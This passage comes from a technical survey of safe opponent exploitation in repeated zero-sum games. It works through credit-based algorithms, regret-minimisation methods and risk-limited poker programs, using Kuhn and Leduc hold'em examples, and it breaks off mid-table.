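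Harsanyi (1982) replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. In the example, treating the three columns as equally likely ignores that z is a mistake. He also thought that game theory could help a player form reasonable expectations about opponents who are not completely rational.

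His objection counts against the equal forecast, but it does not justify returning to the equilibrium strategy. If the row player expects her opponent to play his equilibrium strategy, choosing x and y equally often, then A, B and every mixture of them average 2, so she has no reason to prefer one to another. If she allows for a small probability q that he chooses z instead, B averages 2 + 4q and her equilibrium strategy 2 + 0.5q. The break-even probability falls from 4/11 to zero, so any positive probability of z favours B. Someone who starts her forecast from equilibrium, as Harsanyi suggested, may therefore be quicker to abandon the equilibrium strategy.

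Mutual rationality doesn't exclude z either, since an endless chain of best responses can justify it. To exclude z, the row player has to assume that the column player's expectations about her are correct as well as rational.

### An opponent who foresees her choice

That extra assumption is enough to justify equilibrium play. Suppose the row player believes that, whatever strategy she adopts, the column player will have accurate beliefs about it and respond in his own best interest. He can always hold her to at most the value of the game by playing his equilibrium strategy, so she cannot expect more than the value from any strategy. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees her that much, so it is at least as good as any other.

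Under this belief, she expects B to earn 0, because he would answer it with x, and her equilibrium strategy to earn 2, because he would avoid z. No other strategy in this game earns 2 against an opponent who foresees it, so the equilibrium strategy is her best choice.

The argument is sound, but someone who suspects the opponent will play z has already rejected its premise. Its conclusion is also compatible with Kadane and Larkey's rule, since playing safe is the best response to a particular belief about the opponent. Under that belief, his choice depends on her strategy, whereas in the forecasts above, such as "z with probability 40%, otherwise x", the probabilities stay the same whatever she does.

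A restricted Nash response lies between these two beliefs. It is the best choice for a player who thinks her opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise foresees her strategy. This belief is often too pessimistic in a single round against a stranger, who has no earlier play to learn from. If he is not following the model, he may choose y, or x and y equally often, and B then does at least as well as her equilibrium strategy. The standard of 4/11 is therefore reasonable if he knows how she tends to respond when she suspects z, but stricter than necessary otherwise.

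### Caution before and after the cards are dealt

Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, accepted that the minimax solution is intuitively satisfactory for a game given as a payoff matrix. They gave examples that they believed cast doubt on whether this is still true of games described by their rules, in which players make several moves and learn things along the way. The usual view was that it is still true, because a matrix can represent any such game.

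Kuhn poker shows how such a doubt can arise. Suppose the first player has the Queen, checks and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip for certain and calling could lose 2, so a player who wants the best guarantee from this point on should fold. But every equilibrium strategy calls with the Queen at least a third of the time. If she follows the equilibrium strategy that never bets, except that she always folds the Queen to a bet, an opponent can bluff with every Jack and raise her average loss from 1/18 to 1/6 of a chip per hand.

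An equilibrium strategy thus guarantees her an average over all the cards she might receive, and to get it she may have to accept a worse possible result with one card. The same trade-off can arise in the two-by-three game if she reconsiders after her random draw. When she draws A, her worst result is −1, which she could avoid by switching to B. But if she always switched, she would always play B, and an opponent who knew this would choose x and pay her nothing.

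A player who wants to be safe therefore has to decide at what point, and her choice also affects how much she gains from her opponent's errors. In *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Ponssard (1974) compared several ways of extending the minimax principle to select a single strategy in games with several moves and hidden information, and found that they correspond to different ways of exploiting the opponent's mistakes.

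## Repeated play: risking only what the opponent has given away

In a single round, a player who deviates from equilibrium lowers her guaranteed payoff. Over many rounds, her opponent may make mistakes against her equilibrium strategy, which put her ahead of the value of the game on average. She can then deviate, risking only that lead, and still average at least the value over the whole match, provided she measures the lead correctly.

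### A claim that is true of rock-paper-scissors

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, stated that a player who deviates from equilibrium to exploit an opponent cannot be sure of averaging the game's value. They described a player who has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a 100-round game whose value is zero. She cannot safely switch to a strategy with an exploitability of $1 a round, even though she would lose at most $50 on average in the remaining 50 rounds, because she may have won the first $50 by luck against an opponent who gave nothing away.

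In rock-paper-scissors the claim is correct. Suppose a player sometimes departs from the equal mixture. Before the first round in which she does, she averages zero whatever her opponent chooses. If he knows her method, he can play the best response to her new mixture in that round and the equal mixture from then on. He wins on average in that round and breaks even on average in the others, so her average for the match is below zero.

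The argument assumes that she averages exactly the value before she deviates, so it fails if the opponent can make a mistake that lets her average more. Ganzfried and Sandholm overturned their own claim for this reason a year later, in the first version of *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. Jeary and Turrini describe the earlier statement as a conjecture that the pair later disproved. Safe deviation is possible when the opponent has at least one gift available, meaning a strategy against which some equilibrium strategy earns more than the value. The rock-paper-scissors argument applies to any game without gifts.

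### Keeping the account

Ganzfried and Sandholm's main algorithm has the name "risk what you've won in expectation". The player keeps an account of credit, k, which starts at zero. In each round she does the following:

1. Among the strategies with an exploitability of at most k, she picks the one that earns the most against her model of the opponent.
2. She plays it and sees what the opponent chose.
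3. She works out what her mixed strategy earns on average against that choice, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to k. The result can be negative.
4. She updates her model.

The credit can never fall below zero. A strategy with exploitability at most k averages at least v − k whatever the opponent chooses, so one round can reduce the credit by at most k. After T rounds, the credit equals the sum of her average earnings minus Tv. Since the credit is not negative, she has averaged at least v per round, even if her model was wrong throughout and the opponent knew her algorithm.

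The two-by-three game with no dominated strategies has a value of 2 and one mistake, column z.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The row player's equilibrium strategy chooses A half the time. If she lowers that probability to 1/2 − k/4, her exploitability is k, and at k = 2 she can choose B every time. Suppose the column player always chooses z and the row player's model predicts z from the second round on.

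| Round | Credit before | Probability of A | Average earnings | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 3.375 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.031 | 5.78 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 0 | 6 | 9.66 |

From the fourth round on, she earns as much as anyone could against z. The credit grows quickly because each unit she risks earns her another 1.75 when he chooses z again. Over a long match she finishes only 6.3 units behind a player who chose B from the start with no guarantee.

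A less regular opponent slows her down. Suppose he chooses z 60% of the time and x otherwise, and her model correctly recommends B. While her credit is below 2, she stakes all of it each round, so a single x reduces it to zero. She needs three z's in a row to bring her credit to 5.66, which takes nine rounds on average. After that, B adds 4 to her credit when he chooses z and subtracts 2 when he chooses x, an average gain of 1.6 a round.

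A player can also use credit from a gift to exploit errors that are not gifts. Suppose her opponent chooses z once and then x every time. Choosing x is not a gift, so an equilibrium player gains nothing from it. But his one choice of z gave her a credit of 0.5. If her model now predicts x, she can choose A 62.5% of the time, which earns 2.5 and raises her credit to 1. Over the next two rounds, her credit grows to 1.86 and then 3.2. Always choosing A has an exploitability of 3, so she can now do that and earn 4 a round.

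### Why winnings are the wrong measure

In the third step, the player credits what her mixed strategy earns on average against the opponent's choice and ignores what her own random draw won. In the first round against z, she wins 6 if she draws B and loses 1 if she draws A, but she records a credit of 0.5 either way.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a player who risks her actual winnings can do worse on average than the equilibrium guarantees, even if she departs from equilibrium play only after winning. Suppose she plays the equal mixture in the first of two rounds. If she wins a unit, she risks it in the second round by playing whatever would beat the opponent's first choice. Otherwise she plays the equal mixture again.

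An opponent who knows this rule opens with rock. A third of the time she draws paper and wins, and he then plays scissors against the paper he expects. Her possible totals are as follows:

| Her first draw | After round 1 | Average after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 |

She averages −1/3 in a game worth zero. Her lucky wins and unlucky losses should cancel over the two rounds, but she has given back the wins, so only the losses remain. Her average against his opening rock was exactly zero, so the correct credit was zero.

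### Waiting longer, or borrowing a little

Ganzfried and Sandholm also proposed two algorithms that always play either an equilibrium strategy or a full best response. Both use the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model of the opponent until the credit is large enough for a full best response. "Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible" switches as soon as the credit covers the best response's exploitability for one round. "Best equilibrium followed by full exploitation" waits until the credit covers it for every remaining round.

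Always choosing B has an exploitability of 2, and the equilibrium strategy gains 0.5 credit per round against z, so the one-round condition takes four rounds to meet. In a 100-round match, the stricter condition takes 80 rounds to meet, because the credit is then 40, enough to cover a risk of 2 in each of the 20 remaining rounds.

| Method | When she chooses B every time | Average total over 100 rounds against z |
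|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | Never | 250 |
| Best equilibrium followed by full exploitation | From round 81 | 320 |
| Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible | From round 5 | 586 |
| Risk what you've won in expectation | From round 4 | 593.7 |
| Always B, with no guarantee | From round 1 | 600 |

All but the last guarantee an average of 200 against any opponent. The most cautious algorithm gives up most of the available gain and requires her to know how long the match will last.

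According to Jeary and Turrini, McCracken and Bowling's 2004 method uses the same update to decide how much a player may risk, but adds a small positive allowance f(t) in each round. The average allowance must approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Setting f(t) = β/t, for some constant β, worked well in experiments.

By the same reasoning as before, the player's total expected loss relative to the value cannot exceed the sum of the allowances. With β = 0.1, that sum is about 0.52 after 100 rounds and 0.75 after 1,000. The sum keeps growing, but slowly enough that the bound on the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Because real matches have a finite number of rounds, Jeary and Turrini consider it a serious drawback that the method is safe only in the limit.

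With these allowances, however, a player can exploit an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. A player with an allowance of ε can choose paper with probability 1/3 + ε, rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. She then averages 2ε against rock and no worse than −ε against any choice. Suppose β = 0.1, the first allowance is 0.1, and the opponent always plays rock. She learns this in the first round while playing the equal mixture, and can then risk 0.15 in the second round, 0.48 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth. By the fourth round she can therefore choose paper with certainty, having risked only about a fifth of a unit of her own.

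### Mistakes that she may not see

In a payoff matrix, the player sees the opponent's whole choice. In poker she sees only the actions he took with one card, and if he folds she may not learn the card. In Jeary and Turrini's version of the algorithms, the player estimates what the opponent has given away after each hand by imagining one who took the observed actions with the observed card but otherwise responds perfectly to her strategy. She counts as given away her strategy's average payoff against this imagined opponent over all possible deals, minus the value of the game. The real opponent cannot have played better than the imagined one on average, so she never counts too much.

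Kuhn poker, the three-card game in which Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms, shows how cautious the rule is. Suppose the second player calls every bet, even with the Jack, and otherwise plays his equilibrium strategy. The first player uses the equilibrium strategy with α = 1/3, which always bets with the King, so the second player's calls with the Jack cost him an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. The game is worth −1/18 to the first player, so she averages 1/9 of a chip per hand.

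She sees him call with the Jack only when she has the King and he has the Jack, which is one deal in six. Each time, she adds 1/6 of a chip to her credit, which is his average loss per hand from always calling with the Jack. In the other five deals she sees only what a perfect opponent might do, so she adds nothing. Her credit therefore grows by an average of 1/36 of a chip per hand, a sixth of what he actually loses.

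Her best response to this opponent is to bet every King and every Queen and never bluff with the Jack. It averages 2 with the King, 0 with the Queen and −1 with the Jack, or 1/3 of a chip a hand overall, three times what her equilibrium strategy earns. A perfect opponent would fold the Jack and Queen to these bets and call with the King, and she would average −1/6. Its exploitability is therefore 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9, so a single observed call with the Jack gives her enough credit to use the best response in the next hand.

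While she uses it, her account changes as follows:

| What she sees | Share of hands | Change in credit |
|---|---|---|
| He calls with the Jack | 1/3 | +2/9 |
| He calls with the Queen | 1/6 | +1/18 |
| He calls with the King | 1/6 | −1/9 |
| She has the Jack and checks | 1/3 | −1/9 |

In half of all hands, his play is consistent with perfect play, so she has to charge herself the full 1/9. Her credit still rises by 1/36 of a chip a hand on average. It may run short at first, and she then has to return to equilibrium play for a while, but in a long match it eventually stays high enough for her to exploit him in every hand. Her real lead over the value grows by 7/18 of a chip a hand, 14 times as fast as the credit.

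Hiding folded cards does not change these figures, because a call always leads to a showdown. It matters a great deal if the second player's error is to fold the King, because the first player cannot tell this from correctly folding the Jack. Even if the second player folds to 100 bets in a row, each fold on its own is consistent with perfect play, so the first player gets no credit for any of them.

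She could make use of the 100 folds if she accepted a slightly weaker guarantee. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* builds a set of strategies that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability. Its expected payoff is then above the minimax payoff with high probability. If the opponent can change his strategy at any time, however, his earlier folds are weak evidence of what he will do next.

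*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) takes another approach to games in which players see each other's cards only at a showdown. It starts from a strategy with a known worst-case average and lets the worst-case average of each later plan fall below that by at most a fixed amount, ρ. This limit also covers plans meant to reveal more of the opponent's cards. The player doesn't have to receive a gift first, but the limit applies to each plan separately, so the permitted losses add up. With ρ at 0.01 chips a hand, she could fall 10 chips below her original guarantee over 1,000 hands.

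### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

The algorithms described so far need an exact equilibrium strategy, because the player may use nothing else while her credit is zero. In large games she usually has only an approximation. Jeary and Turrini therefore calculate the credit using the worst-case average payoff of her starting strategy instead of the value of the game. They call a method prime-safe if it never risks this lower guarantee, and they adapt all three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms to be prime-safe.

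In the two-by-three game, suppose the row player's best available strategy is to choose A 40% of the time. This strategy averages 1.6 against x, 2.4 against y and 3.2 against z, so her guarantee is 1.6 a round instead of 2. If the column player chooses z in the first round, she adds 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 to the amount she can risk. Always choosing B can average as little as 0, which is 1.6 below her guarantee, so she can switch to it in the second round. With an exact equilibrium strategy, she could not switch until the fifth round under the corresponding algorithm.

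She starts sooner because she counts as credit some of what she would have kept by playing an exact equilibrium. An opponent who plays his equilibrium strategy, choosing x and y equally often, gives her 0.4 of credit a round on average because he doesn't take full advantage of her mistake, although he makes none himself.

The same change allows exploitation in rock-paper-scissors. A player who starts with 40% paper and 30% each of rock and scissors gets credit whenever her opponent plays anything but scissors, though she is guaranteed only −0.1 a round on average.

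### An opponent who feigns weakness

An opponent can deliberately play badly until the other player adapts, and then exploit the adaptation. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes this danger from that of a model that is inaccurate even though the opponent isn't being deceptive, and argues that most earlier methods handle only one of the two well.

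Suppose the column player in the two-by-three game chooses z three times and then x. A row player who doesn't track how much he has given away plays her equilibrium strategy in the first round and then the best response to the frequencies she has seen. She earns an average of 2.5 in the first round and 6 in each of the next two, for a total 8.5 above the value of three rounds. But B remains her best response as long as z makes up more than 4/11 of his past choices, so she plays it for six rounds of x and earns nothing. After nine rounds she has 14.5 units, so by pretending to be weak he has left her 3.5 short of the 18 that her equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed.

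A player who risks only her credit earns an average total of 11.66 units in the first three rounds and has a credit of 5.66. When her opponent switches to x, she loses 2 units of credit in the fourth round, 2 in the fifth and the remaining 1.66 in the sixth. Her average total is then exactly 12 units, the value of the game over six rounds. With no credit left, she returns to her equilibrium strategy, and he cannot push her average below the value of the game.

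His trick has therefore earned him nothing on average, but she has also lost everything she had gained. The algorithm lets her risk all her credit but doesn't require her to. If she never staked more than half of it, a run of x's would leave her with some, but she would gain more slowly against an opponent who really is weak.

### Learning without a model

Another approach starts from the player's regret, which is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual choices than she did. In 1999, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed a simple way to keep regret small in repeated games. The player gives each option a weight, and after every round she multiplies it by a factor that is larger the more the option would have earned. She then chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight.

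If payoffs span one unit and there are n options, a suitable factor keeps her expected regret over T rounds below √(T ln n / 2). Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit, to about 47 units over 1,000 rounds. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the weights reach 65% paper, 25% rock and 10% scissors after 20 rounds.

The limit applies to every fixed strategy, including her equilibrium strategy, which would have earned at least the value in every round. She therefore falls at most 47 units below the value on average, but may earn far more. Always playing paper wins 1,000 units from the rock player, so she wins at least 953. Against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and splits the rest equally, the best fixed choice averages 400 units, so she averages at least 353.

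An opponent who feigns weakness does little damage here. Suppose he plays rock for 500 rounds and then scissors for 500. She still favours paper for about 250 rounds after he switches, because it has the best record, and she loses much of her early gain. Rock then overtakes paper and she starts winning again. Always playing rock would have won 500 units over the match, so she wins at least 453.

The loss per round disappears in long matches only if the player makes smaller changes to the weights the longer the match is. A player who always uses the same factor can lose a steady amount per round to an opponent who knows it. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) works out an opponent's best play against Hedge, a rule of this kind. In two examples, the opponent averages about 0.667 and 0.894 a round in games worth 0.6 and 0.7 to him.

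### Putting a fixed total at risk

An equilibrium player risks nothing but may gain nothing, while a player who minimises regret can lose an amount that grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best of Both Worlds* that a player can limit her total expected loss to a constant, however long the match, and still win an amount proportional to T from an exploitable opponent, even if she sees only the payoff of the option she chose. Earlier researchers had shown this for a player who learns after each round what all her options would have earned.

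Their algorithm mixes an equilibrium strategy with a learning rule. The learning rule starts with a weight of 1/R, where R is an upper limit on its regret, so its errors can lower her earnings by at most about one unit. If the equilibrium strategy has earned much less than some other strategy would have, she doubles the weight and restarts the learning rule. She does this only after the previous stage has earned her enough to cover the new risk.

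By the start of stage k, she is at least 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻² = 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 units ahead of the equilibrium strategy, according to estimates that are correct on average. In stage k she can lose at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ units. Whenever the match ends, her expected total is therefore at most one unit below what the equilibrium strategy would have earned. As in Ganzfried and Sandholm's account, she risks what she has gained, but here she also risks one unit of her own at the start.

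This is consistent with the impossibility of safe exploitation in rock-paper-scissors, which rules out only risk-free deviations. Payoffs in the theorem are on a scale from 0 to 1, so one unit in the theorem equals two in rock-paper-scissors. Over 1,000 rounds, a total risk of two units averages 0.002 a round.

The result requires the equilibrium strategy to use every option with at least some probability δ, so that she can learn how each option performs just by playing that strategy. If it never used an option, she would have to depart from it and risk a loss to try that option. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore shows that she then cannot keep her loss below a constant in the extreme case where the safe strategy is a single option. Müller and colleagues suggest that she can ignore the options her equilibrium strategy does not use. The limit on her losses still holds, but she may miss the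 best way to exploit a particular opponent.

Müller and colleagues present their results for symmetric games, in which the value is zero, but the results also hold in other games, where the constant limits how far she falls below the value. They prove the linear gains for an opponent whose choices do not react to hers, while the limit on losses holds however he plays.

The guarantee of large gains also takes many rounds to have any effect. In rock-paper-scissors δ is 1/3, and the published formula gives R ≈ 141 for a match of 1,000 rounds. Against an opponent who always plays rock, she needs about 560 rounds to double the learning rule's weight for the first time, from 0.7% to 1.4%. It stays there for the rest of the match, and she wins about 10 units at most. In a match of a million rounds, she gives the learning rule full weight after roughly 230,000 rounds and wins nearly every round after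 that. Müller and colleagues prove that some slowing is unavoidable when the equilibrium strategy rarely uses an option.

A player who kept a credit account could also limit her total loss by starting with a small credit of her own. She might exploit the rock player within a few rounds, but she would not be sure to gain from less regular opponents. Suppose she starts with 0.1 against the opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time, and stakes all of it on a strategy that favours rock. If he plays scissors, her credit triples. The other 40% of the time, she loses it all and has to play the equal mixture for the rest of the match, because nobody can give her a gift in rock-paper-scissors. Müller and colleagues make the same point about Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, which limit what a player can lose without guaranteeing how much she will gain.

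## Leduc and Texas hold'em: how much equilibrium wins, and how much it leaves

Trying to exploit a weak opponent is worth some risk only if it could win much more than an equilibrium strategy already does. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly, an equilibrium strategy earns about a quarter of what a best response would against a varied set of weak players. In Texas hold'em, near-equilibrium programs have beaten professionals by wide margins, but nobody knows how much more the programs could have won.

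### What equilibrium earns from weak players

The Leduc deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card and a second round follows. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round. If nobody folds, a player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. Players can face 288 distinguishable situations, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker.

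*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured how much an equilibrium strategy and a best response each earn from fixed Leduc players. The table shows the earnings against eight of these players, in chips per hand. The results average over both seats, so the game's value is zero and everything the equilibrium strategy earns is surplus.

| Opponent | Habit | Equilibrium strategy | Best response | Equilibrium's share |
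|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any legal action | 0.66 | 2.38 | 28% |
| Calling station | Always checks or calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 44% |
| Folder | Folds to 95% of bets | 0.58 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Loose aggressive | Bets and raises too often | 0.54 | 1.83 | 29% |
| Maniac | Bets or raises almost always | 0.37 | 2.37 | 15% |
| Aggressive fish | Raises early, then gives up without a pair | 0.22 | 1.95 | 11% |
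| Rock | Rarely bets, folds weak cards | 0.22 | 0.52 | 42% |
| Nit | Continues only with strong cards | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |

Against these eight players and 12 others, the equilibrium strategy wins an average of 0.48 chips a hand and the best response wins 1.76, so equilibrium play earns 27% of the maximum.

The equilibrium strategy's share of the possible winnings depends on the kind of error its opponent makes. The folder gives away chips that almost any sensible strategy would pick up. A strategy could win far more from the maniac, but the equilibrium strategy folds many weak cards to his bets, even though he bets with every card. It earns 0.61 chips a hand against him when it acts second, but only 0.12 when it acts first.

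The nit seldom puts chips into the pot with a weak card, so he loses almost nothing extra to an equilibrium player (the 0.03 in the table comes from 20,000 simulated hands and may be partly luck). But he folds so often that an opponent who knew his habits could win 0.60 a hand from him.

### A tournament between approximate equilibria

Most programs in a poker competition are much stronger than these players. To study such a field, Waugh solved 25 versions of Leduc hold'em, in some of which players see less than the real rules allow. In the second round, a player with a restricted view knows only whether her card matches the shared card. She may also be unable to tell some cards apart in the first round, such as a Queen from a King with the view "J, QK".

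Four restricted views and one full view give 25 combinations for the two players. Each entrant used equilibrium strategies for one combination and did not adapt to its opponents. One entrant therefore played the exact equilibrium of the real game, and the other 24 played approximations.

Waugh ranked the entrants in two ways, by total winnings and by repeatedly removing the entrant that won least against those remaining. The table shows some of the results, converted to chips per hand. The last column gives the domination value, which is the most that a strategy loses on average to any equilibrium strategy.

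| Own view | Opponent's assumed view | Average winnings | Rank by total | Rank by removal | Exploitability | Domination value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | J, QK | 0.198 | 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Full | J, Q, K | 0.177 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Full | JQ, K | 0.155 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Full | Full (exact equilibrium) | 0.148 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| J, Q, K | JQK | 0.015 | 12 | 17 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
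| JQK | Full | −0.211 | 24 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| JQK | JQK | −0.337 | 25 | 25 | 1.22 | 0.57 |

The exact equilibrium beat all 24 approximations, by 0.02 to 0.52 chips a hand. That is enough to win under the removal rule. Winnings within any group sum to zero, so a player who beats everyone left can never be last.

The exact equilibrium came fourth by total winnings because three entrants won more from the weak players. The winner lost 0.05 a hand to the equilibrium and beat everyone else. It won 0.50 a hand from one weak entrant, while the equilibrium won 0.18. The three entrants ahead of the equilibrium had all prepared for an opponent with a restricted view. Most of the field had such a view, so the three could exploit this weakness without observing their opponents.

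Exploitability correlated only weakly with an entrant's rank, at 0.15 by total winnings and 0.30 by removal. One strategy that finished 12th by total winnings was more exploitable than always folding, which loses 1 chip a hand. Another had an exploitability of only 0.40 and came 24th. Domination value correlated much more strongly with rank, at 0.84 by total winnings and 0.87 by removal.

This fits a field in which no player looks for weaknesses in the others, so an entrant usually loses nothing by having predictable habits. But domination value does not measure how much a strategy wins from others, and the overall winner had only the sixth-lowest value.

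Waugh found the same pattern with strategy grafting, which solves parts of the game in more detail and attaches the results to a simpler base strategy. One grafted strategy was more exploitable than its base (1.55 versus 1.22), but its domination value was lower (0.18 versus 0.27). In a larger tournament, it finished eighth of 32 by total winnings.

### What a limited risk buys

The tournament's winner used a guess about opponents in general. A player who has observed a particular opponent can try to win more by modeling him, and restricted Nash responses let her choose how much to rely on that model.

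Johanson (2016) explains in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that a model built from a limited number of hands may contain few or no observations of some situations. A restricted Nash response relies on all parts of the model equally, so it can do badly where the model is little more than a guess. In 2009, Johanson and Michael Bowling addressed this problem with the data-biased response, which sets a separate weight for each situation according to how much evidence there is. Where the player has seen nothing, she can treat the opponent as free to choose his best play.

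Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine this idea with a fixed limit on risk. Their program starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy and reviews it at six points in an 800-hand match. At each review it does the following:

1. It sorts the opponent's past actions into 12 groups, according to his hand and whether he was facing a raise. When it has not seen his card, it divides the observation among the cards he could have held.
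2. It calculates a confidence interval for the frequency of each action in each group, 30 in all. It treats a frequency as an error only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model from the smallest errors that the intervals allow.
4. It computes responses that put increasing weight on this model, then finds the exact exploitability of each response by calculating the best reply to it.
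5. It plays a response only if its exploitability is at most 0.15 chips a hand.

The fourth step does not use the model to measure risk, so a wrong model may lower the program's gain but cannot raise its exploitability above the limit. The limit applies to each hand separately, so over 800 hands the program could in principle lose 120 chips on average, unlike a player who risks only the credit she has built up.

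Li and Huang tested it against 24 opponents. Twelve played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand to a bet. The other 12 departed slightly from equilibrium in every situation. The table shows several methods' average gain, in chips per hand, over the last fifth of the match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
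|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Data-biased response with a fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.14 |
| Full best response only after test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | 11 | Not reported |

The program captured 18% of the gain available to a player with perfect knowledge. Playing a best response in half of all hands earned slightly more but was almost 14 times as exploitable. This fixed weight of 0.5 stayed within the limit here, but the method doesn't enforce that limit. In a smaller test, a weight of 0.7 had an exploitability of 0.248.

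Li and Huang define gain as earnings above the value of the game, yet list the equilibrium strategy's gain as zero "by construction". An equilibrium strategy would normally earn more than that value against an opponent who folds the best hand, so it is unclear whether the gains in the table include this surplus or come on top of it.

With a perfect model of the opponent, a program can get much of the possible gain without becoming very exploitable. Against an opponent who called far too often, a response with a weight of 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against a milder opponent, the program could gain almost nothing within the limit. A full best response to the mildest opponent tested had an exploitability of 3.01, the highest of those compared. Exploiting small errors can therefore require an extreme response, which gains little if the model is right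 and loses heavily if it is wrong.

Gains tend to grow more slowly as the risk limit rises. Against a set of six opponents, doubling the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the average gain by 46%, from 0.160 to 0.234.

### How long small errors stay hidden

Most of the gain came from the opponents with isolated blunders. The data-biased response with a fixed weight of 0.5, which detected errors the same way, gained 0.370 a hand from them but only 0.017 from the opponents with small errors everywhere, of whom it exploited just two.

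Suppose an opponent raises 28% of the time in situations where an equilibrium player raises 10% of the time. Li and Huang estimate that their program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm this error, while 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations per group.

Much of the delay comes from guarding against false alarms. Because of the 10-point margin, the frequency counts as an error only if it is clearly above 20%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around 28% would exclude 20% after about 120 observations. But the program checks 30 frequencies repeatedly and keeps the chance of any false alarm during the match below 5%, which requires much wider intervals.

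In longer matches, the program exploited more of the 12 opponents with small errors. With a somewhat more sensitive test, it exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em with five ranks of card, the numbers were zero, one and four.

A program can fail to detect even a large mistake if the situation is rare. Three opponents in the five-rank game played badly when they had paired the shared card and faced a bet. A best response would have won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips a hand from them, but the program gained nothing in 800 hands because it saw too few examples.

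### Opponents who set traps

Li and Huang also tested opponents who reacted to the program. One opponent calculated a best response every time the program changed its strategy. The program's largest expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips. Without the limit on exploitability, the same program lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand.

Another opponent made obvious errors until the program began to exploit them, then switched to a best response. Over 800 hands, this trick cost the program an average of 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 in total. It cost the unlimited version 1.25 chips a hand, or 1,000 in total.

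The limit therefore reduced the gain against weak opponents somewhat but prevented very large losses to deceptive ones. Whether 0.15 is the right limit depends on how likely deceptive opponents are, which the experiments do not cover.

### Learning to exploit by practice

Murgoci and colleagues' program, AlphaExploitem, is a neural network that reads a record of earlier hands against the same player. It has no explicit model of its opponent and no limit on risk. The researchers trained it against copies of itself, its earlier versions and the eight weak players in the first table.

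AlphaExploitem earned 1.10 chips a hand from those eight players, 72% of what a best response would earn. It earned 1.16, or 60%, from 12 weak players it had never played. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its earnings fell to 0.54 against the first group and 0.52 against the second, compared with 0.41 and 0.53 for the equilibrium strategy. Its advantage over the equilibrium strategy against unfamiliar players therefore came entirely from the record of their earlier hands.

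These shares are far above Li and Huang's 18%, but the tests differed. The opponents in Murgoci and colleagues' tests had crude habits that showed in almost every hand, and the program had trained against similar players. Every test opponent in Leduc, and all but one in Kuhn poker, followed a fixed strategy.

AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. Murgoci and colleagues present this as evidence of sound play, and it does show that the program makes few serious mistakes. But a strategy can break even against an equilibrium player and still be highly exploitable. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is an example. The researchers did not report AlphaExploitem's exploitability, so their results do not show how much a deceptive opponent could win from it.

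### Adjusting one part of the game at a time

Large games take too long to solve again in full whenever the opponent model changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* proposes starting from a precomputed blueprint strategy and recalculating only the part of the game the players have reached.

The method estimates how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand at that point, but assumes he will play perfectly from then on. It then balances the result for the estimated hands against the worst case for any hand, using a chosen weight. Another version also predicts the opponent's later actions. The researchers compared the two versions using a slightly inaccurate model of an opponent whose strategy was close to equilibrium. The table uses the paper's own scale.

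| Weight on exploitation | Winnings, estimated hands only | Exploitability, estimated hands only | Winnings, predicted actions | Exploitability, predicted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 29 | 5.2 | 29 |
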